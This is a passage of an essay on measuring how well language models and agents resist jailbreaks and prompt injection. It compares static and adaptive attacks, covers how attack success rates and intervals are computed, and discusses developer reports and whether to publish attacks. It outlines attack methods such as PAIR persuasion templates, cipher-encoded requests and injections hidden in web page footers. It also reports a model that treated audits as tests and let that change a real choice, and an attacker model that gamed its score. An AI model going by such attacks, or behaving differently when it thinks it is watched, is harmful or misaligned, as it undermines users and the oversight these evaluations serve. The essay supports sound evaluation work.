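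These terms keep effective attacks away from criminals, but they limit what independent testers can learn. A tester who runs the 95 public attacks on one of those closed models should expect a success rate near zero, because the organisers selected attacks that had failed on those models. The tester would learn very little about the model's safety from that result.

### What static sets do well

Testing with a static set takes far fewer agent runs. AgentDojo's default message needs one run per case, while the search by Nasr and colleagues could use 800. He, Wang and colleagues consider such searches impractical for producing the thousands of examples that training requires.

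With a static set, every model also receives the same text, so a difference between two models can't come from a more skilful attacker or a lucky search. This makes static sets useful for tracking changes. CAISI reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. That improvement was real, even though attacks written for the new model succeeded.

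The same property helps developers catch regressions. Suppose an agent resists every attack in a fixed set in March, but 30 of them succeed after an update in April. The developer knows that the update weakened something and can rerun those 30 attacks to check a fix. An adaptive test would work poorly for this because the attacks would change along with the agent.

But repeating a test only works if the tester knows what is being tested. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update hosted models without announcing it, and may patch them against newly published attacks.

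Testers can also reuse the attacks from an adaptive test as a static set. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 successful attacks from the competition. When they reran them, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that was not in the competition.

This comparison favours the newer model, because the set includes attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the organisers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from that model. Even if all 369 worked on it again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 36% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore clearly better at resisting this set, though its resistance to attacks written for it remains unknown.

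The model that a set of attacks was collected from matters as much as the set's age. None of the saved attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks collected from strong models are therefore a harder test for every model, and a set collected from weak models can make a strong model look invulnerable.

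### How good was the attacker?

The main objection to adaptive tests is that a low success rate may reflect a weak attacker. He, Wang and colleagues ran two automated adaptive searches against gpt-oss-20b on 40 AgentDojo tasks, each with about 250 attempts per task. TAP succeeded on 50% of the tasks, and a genetic search, which breeds new attacks from earlier ones, succeeded on 92.5%. A team that ran only TAP would have greatly underestimated the danger.

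Attack success rates for Meta SecAlign vary even more. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the version with 70 billion parameters, but He, Wang and colleagues reached at most 12.5% against one with 8 billion. The smaller model may be safer in some respects, perhaps because it is worse at carrying out the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues also used a stronger search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks with up to 800 queries, while the other team used a model with 4 billion parameters and about 250 attempts. Even with no defence, the weaker search succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks.

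More computation doesn't fix a search that overlooks a kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular kind of injection, the figure fell to 36%. The general attacker could have used that kind too, but evidently did not use it as well as it could have.

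Using several attackers helps. Jain and colleagues pooled three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone.

Results from human attackers also depend on their skill, which can make a defence look harmful. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a higher share of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter than without it on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have helped attackers. More likely, different people took part in the two challenges, or participants reused in one what had worked in the other.

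An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the scoring. Nasr and colleagues describe one that raised its score by repeating a string until the model echoed it, which gave no useful information about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### Thousands of attacks, or one attack thousands of times?

A very large static set does not necessarily avoid these problems, because the number of attacks is a poor guide to their variety. He, Wang and colleagues compared two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that generate injections for training a model to resist them. On Qwen3 4B, PISmith broke 69% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

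The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three attacks that neither copy had seen. For each copy, they recorded the success rate of the best attack, which was 47.5% for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% for the other. Across two models and two training methods, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons.

These results are suggestive but not conclusive. Each comparison used only 40 tasks, so the largest gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, could be due to chance. The other three gaps were one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates reflect its known weak spots rather than its average behaviour.

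He, Wang and colleagues used language models to describe how each successful injection worked, then measured how well the techniques in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this coverage stopped improving early, although the number of successful attacks kept growing. The tools had rules to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording, which a tool can produce without finding a new technique.

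The study concerned training, and nobody has shown the same effect in test sets. It seems likely to carry over, since 7,000 rewordings of a few techniques would test a model's resistance only to those techniques. The near-copies in AdvBench create the same problem on a smaller scale. Adaptive tests can have it too, because a search that scores only successes is rewarded for repeating what has already worked. Damianakis and Psounis therefore suggest reporting how many kinds of attack succeeded alongside the success rate. In one comparison they cite, the search with the higher success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the other found 81.

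### What each kind of test can establish

An attack that achieves a realistic goal shows that the defence has a weakness, whether the attack is old or new. If every attack fails, what we can conclude depends on which kind was used.

When a fixed set of attacks fails, the tester has shown that the model resists those texts under those settings. This is enough for checking an update or confirming that a patch works. It is also some evidence that the model resists attackers who copy known attacks from the internet unchanged. It doesn't show that a defence works against someone who will look for a way around it.

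A failed adaptive attack is better evidence for a defence than a failed static one, but its value still depends on the effort put into the attack. He, Wang and colleagues trained models with their own method and reported average success rates below 0.5% for AgentDojo's static attacks and at most 10% for the two searches. The second figure is more useful, but the searches had no instructions specific to the defence and relied on small models to write the attacks, so a stronger attacker might do considerably better. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

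Confidence in some defences comes from their design, and a test mainly checks whether the developers built them correctly. One such design plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because an injection could not change the plan in most of their chosen cases. The drawback is that the agent can't handle many tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in an email that the user has asked it to act on.

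## What should a robustness report state?

No test can prove that a defence works, so a robustness report is mainly useful as a record of what the testers tried and what happened. Leaving out one test condition can make the result impossible to interpret.

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can spend | A rate for someone with the model's weights doesn't apply to someone with a chat window |
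| Goals | The full list, how the testers chose it, and what they dropped | Mild requests raise every rate, and near-copies make a test look bigger than it is |
| Attack designs and their age | Kind, source, date, number of wordings, and any revision against this model | Developers may have trained against an old attack |
| Benign control | How often the "success" event happens with no attack | Some successes would have happened anyway |
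| Unframed attack | The rate for the plain request or command on the same goals | Without it, nobody can tell what the framing added |
| Repeated-sampling baseline | The any-of-K rate of the unmodified request | Asking again may work as well as the attack |
| Attempt budget | Tries and computation per goal, including the work of finding the attack | More tries raise the rate of almost any attack |
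| Model settings | Version, date, system prompt, temperature, filters | Changing any of them makes a different system |
| Judge | The definition of success, and the judge's error rates for each attack | Judges make more mistakes on some attacks than on others |
| Unit of counting | Share of goals or share of attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts but 35% of scenarios in the same competition |
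| Uncertainty | An interval, and what it covers | A small test can miss a common failure |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend several of these, including an explicit definition of success and equal response budgets.

Disagreements over what counts as a successful attack can become public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak. Both could be right if they define a jailbreak differently.

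### Settings and safeguards

Small technical choices can greatly change an attack's success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B several times, changing one or two details of the set-up each time. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these set-ups.

| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template | 77% |
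| Default template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Meta's template, model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Here, a different template and a compressed model cut GCG's success rate from 85% to 71%, though neither change was intended as a defence. A new defence that achieved the same reduction would probably look worth publishing.

System prompts can also make a model safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API with no system prompt. The claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions. Anthropic found a similar improvement for Mythos 5.1. A report that gives a jailbreak rate for Opus 5 should therefore state which of these two setups the testers used.

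Filters outside the model can hide a weakness inside it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. An early version with the biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening, while versions with full production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the model itself had nearly stopped refusing.

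### One attack, many configurations

Most automated attacks have settings of their own, and papers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that a paper should give the whole distribution of success over the configurations it tried. Their main example is PAIR, which comes with three templates that tell the attacking model what style of persuasion to use. They tried each template on 100 HarmBench requests, with one, two or three rounds of revision. These are the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model:

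| Rounds | Role-play | Logical appeal | Authority | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% |
| 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% |
| 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

The authority template was the best single template at every depth, but the any-template rate, which counts requests where at least one of the three templates succeeded, was always much higher. With one round, the authority template succeeded on 24 requests and the other two added 24 more. Maple and colleagues conclude that a developer who studied only the best configuration would miss many of the requests that the attack can get answered. Qwen3 0.6B showed a similar gap after three rounds, when the best template succeeded on 75% of requests and at least one of the three succeeded on 93%.

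The obvious objection is that three templates also get three times as many tries. Maple and colleagues ran a single search per template to keep repeated sampling out of the results, but combining the templates brings it back in. A fairer comparison holds the number of queries fixed. Three templates with one round each use three queries and reached 48% on Mistral. One template with three rounds also uses up to three, and reached between 53% and 69%. On this model, revising one attack was a better use of three queries than trying three different ones. (On Qwen the three templates got 66%, which beat two of the single templates and lost to the third.)

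It isn't clear that the templates have different strengths, either. If each template's successes had fallen on the 100 requests at random, the any-template rate after one round would have been

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 ≈ 49%

The observed figure was 48%. The same calculation gives 79% for two rounds and 93% for three, a little above the observed 75% and 88%. So the successes overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or slightly more. Three fresh runs of the authority template might have done just as well, but Maple and colleagues don't report that control.

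The any-template rate is still worth reporting, provided the number of queries appears next to it. An attacker who can try three templates probably will, and 88% describes that attacker's success rate with nine queries better than 69% does.

They also propose a measure of how unusual the best configuration is:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A score of 0 means every configuration does equally well, and a score near 1 means almost all the success comes from one or a few. For PAIR on Mistral, the mean over nine configurations was 39.7%, so the score is (69 − 39.7)/69, or about 0.42.

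This measure depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. Their second example is an attack that teaches the model a substitution cipher and then sends the request in it. Across 36 configurations on Mistral, the best ASR was 81% and the mean was 16%, for a score of 0.80. But 20 of the 36 succeeded at most 2% of the time. If the researchers had tried only the six configurations in the most successful group, the mean would have been 66% and the score 0.19. Adding ineffective configurations makes an attack look more erratic without changing what it can do, so a list of configurations with their success rates is more informative than the score. Maple and colleagues also ask for that list.

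In the most successful group on the list, the cipher leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so nothing is encoded. Configurations that did change letters never got above 28% on Mistral. The paper doesn't include a run with the unmodified requests, so it is impossible to know whether the attack contributed to the 81%.

### How uncertain is the rate?

Chance adds further doubt. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, none of the 50 plain requests succeeded on Llama 2 under the rubric-based judge, while the science-fiction template succeeded on 16 of 50 on Vicuna. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. The simplest textbook formula breaks down at zero, where it gives an interval of no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

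(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

When p̂ is 0, the upper end of the interval reduces to z²/(n + z²), which for 50 trials is 3.84/53.84, or about 7%. A model that answers one harmful request in 30 would still pass all 50 trials about 18% of the time. For 16 successes in 50, the interval runs from 21% to 46%.

Beyer and colleagues found that the usual sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items and that researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 items. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true success rate between 41.7% and 58.3%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many requests. They add that papers seldom report any uncertainty, and that the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests because requests from actual users won't resemble the test set.

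These formulas also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester puts 50 goals into each of ten role-play templates and gets 50 successes in 500 tries. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 8% to 13%. But if the model has learned to recognise one of the templates, all 50 tries with that template will probably fail together, so the interval may be too narrow.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each template gets m tries, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tries that share a template, then n tries are worth about

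n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 500 tries are worth about 46, and the interval widens to 4–22%. More goals would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of goals, ten templates at this correlation are worth at most 50 independent tries. The tester needs more templates. Repeated tries on the same goal have the same problem, so 50 goals tried 100 times each are far from 5,000 separate tests of a model.

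### What developers report now

The leading developers publish a system card, a long document of test results, with each major model. These cards cover some of the items in the table in more detail than most academic papers do, but each developer uses its own tests.

Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A jailbreak rate for one in those subjects may therefore not hold for the other.

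For prompt injection, one of Anthropic's cards has separate headings for outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for attacks that work. Its card for Opus 5 also states the number of attempts. On a test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If 2.0% is the share of cases with at least one success, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.13%, if every case is equally vulnerable, to 2.0%, if attacks always succeed in a few cases and never in the rest. A company that published only the first-attempt rate could therefore report a much lower figure without saying anything false.

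The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but the Wilson interval for 0 of 129 reaches about 3%, so the "may" in the headline is still justified.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate sections. The company bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. In October it published an update on two cheaper models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. Giving results for several budgets is good practice because the ranking of two systems can change with the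 number of tries.

GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% can't be meaningfully compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the attacks came from different places and there is no reason to think the budgets or definitions of success match. OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming method. Bao says GPT-Red is also part of the adversarial training that hardens the models, so a reader would want to know whether OpenAI kept the test attacks out of training.

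OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In the overview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted what the models refuse in high-risk areas. Similarly, after SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark. Both versions were called GPT-6.2 Astra, so a robustness figure for it needs a date as well as the model's name.

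Scores from different cards may not be comparable even when the test has the same name. For the GPT-5.2 card in December 2025, OpenAI removed every StrongREJECT request that all its models had consistently handled safely, because the test had become too easy. Removing them makes differences between models easier to see but also lowers the scores. If a model fails on 6 of 300 requests and the tester removes 200 that no model fails on, its failure rate goes from 2% to 6% with no change in behaviour.

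Current models often recognise when they are being tested, a problem that most older papers could ignore. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, and objects that the system card gives little idea of how the behaviour changed. Those audits were not jailbreak tests, but the same doubt applies to an injection test in which the bank, the emails and the thief are all obviously fake. Bao mentions OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes made the opposite error and mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A robustness report should therefore add to the table how often the model appeared to notice that it was being tested.

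### A short model report

A usable report can be brief. This one is invented, and describes a test of an assistant that summarises web pages:

> We tested the October version of the assistant with its normal system prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and its injection filter on. The attacker can edit one web page, knows that a language model will read it, and never sees a summary. The attacker's goal on each of 100 pages is to get one unrelated word into the summary. We wrote five framed wordings in September without access to the assistant. We put both these and the plain command in the page footer. We made ten tries on each page per condition, with two tries for each wording of the framed attack, in random order. A program searched for the word, and two people read every summary it accepted. They rejected those that quoted the word only to warn the user about the command. This removed one page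 from the plain command's total and six from the framed attack's.

| Condition | Pages with a success on the first try | Pages with a success in ten tries | 95% interval for ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 3 | 1–8% |
| Plain command | 2 | 9 | 5–16% |
| Framed attack | 6 | 31 | 23–41% |

> The five wordings succeeded on 22, 12, 6, 3 and 0 pages.

Ten tries make sense for this attacker because each visitor who asks for a summary of the page triggers another try. The repeated-sampling baseline is the plain command, tried ten times.

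The results support the claim that, with the filter on, these five wordings got the word into a summary on many more pages than repeating the plain command did. They don't support the claim that the assistant blocks 69% of prompt injections, because nobody revised the attacks after seeing them fail, and a page with a hundred visitors gets more than ten tries. Getting a word into a summary is also much less serious than stealing a file. The report can't show that the filter works, because there was no run with the filter off.

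The last line of the report matters because the interval in the table accounts for a different choice of pages but not for a different choice of wordings. One wording succeeded on 22 of the 31 pages. Without it, the other four would have succeeded on between 12 and 21 pages, a range entirely below the interval.

### Publishing the attacks

The invented report leaves out the text of its five wordings. Other researchers would need that text to repeat the test exactly, because two papers can use the same name for different attacks, and a detail such as the user's name in the message can change the result. Withholding the text also costs other researchers money. Beyer and colleagues note that when a paper uses an undocumented subset of requests, anyone who wants a fair comparison must run all the baselines again. With the saved attacks, they could avoid much of that work.

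A working attack is as useful to criminals as to researchers. Publishing it can also spoil the test, because developers will train against the text and later models may pass by recognising it. Testing with a harmless goal, such as making the model output a stray word, only partly reduces the danger, because someone can put a harmful command in the same wording.

How much to publish should depend on the attack and on whether anyone can fix the problem. Publishing unmodified requests, or templates that have been on public websites since 2023, gives attackers almost nothing new, but publishing a new method that works on many current products could help them. A company can update a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

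Testers of a hosted model can report their findings to the developer before publishing them. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, after the fix. The Gray Swan competition's organisers instead gave the full set of attacks to two government institutes and released a small sample to the public.

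Testers can publish much of what a reader needs from the start. A table of the goals each attack succeeded on contains no usable attack wording, but it lets readers calculate the any-template rate, check how much two attacks overlap and recalculate the intervals. Maple and colleagues point out that published success rates alone don't allow this. Testers can also publish their goals, settings and judging code, along with a digital fingerprint of the attack file so that others can confirm that any text released later is the text used in the tests.

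This doesn't let outsiders check whether the attacks were any good. If a developer keeps its attacks secret and reports a success rate near zero, the model may be very strong or the attacks may be weak. Readers have to trust the developer's description unless an independent group with access to the text of the attacks has also run the test.
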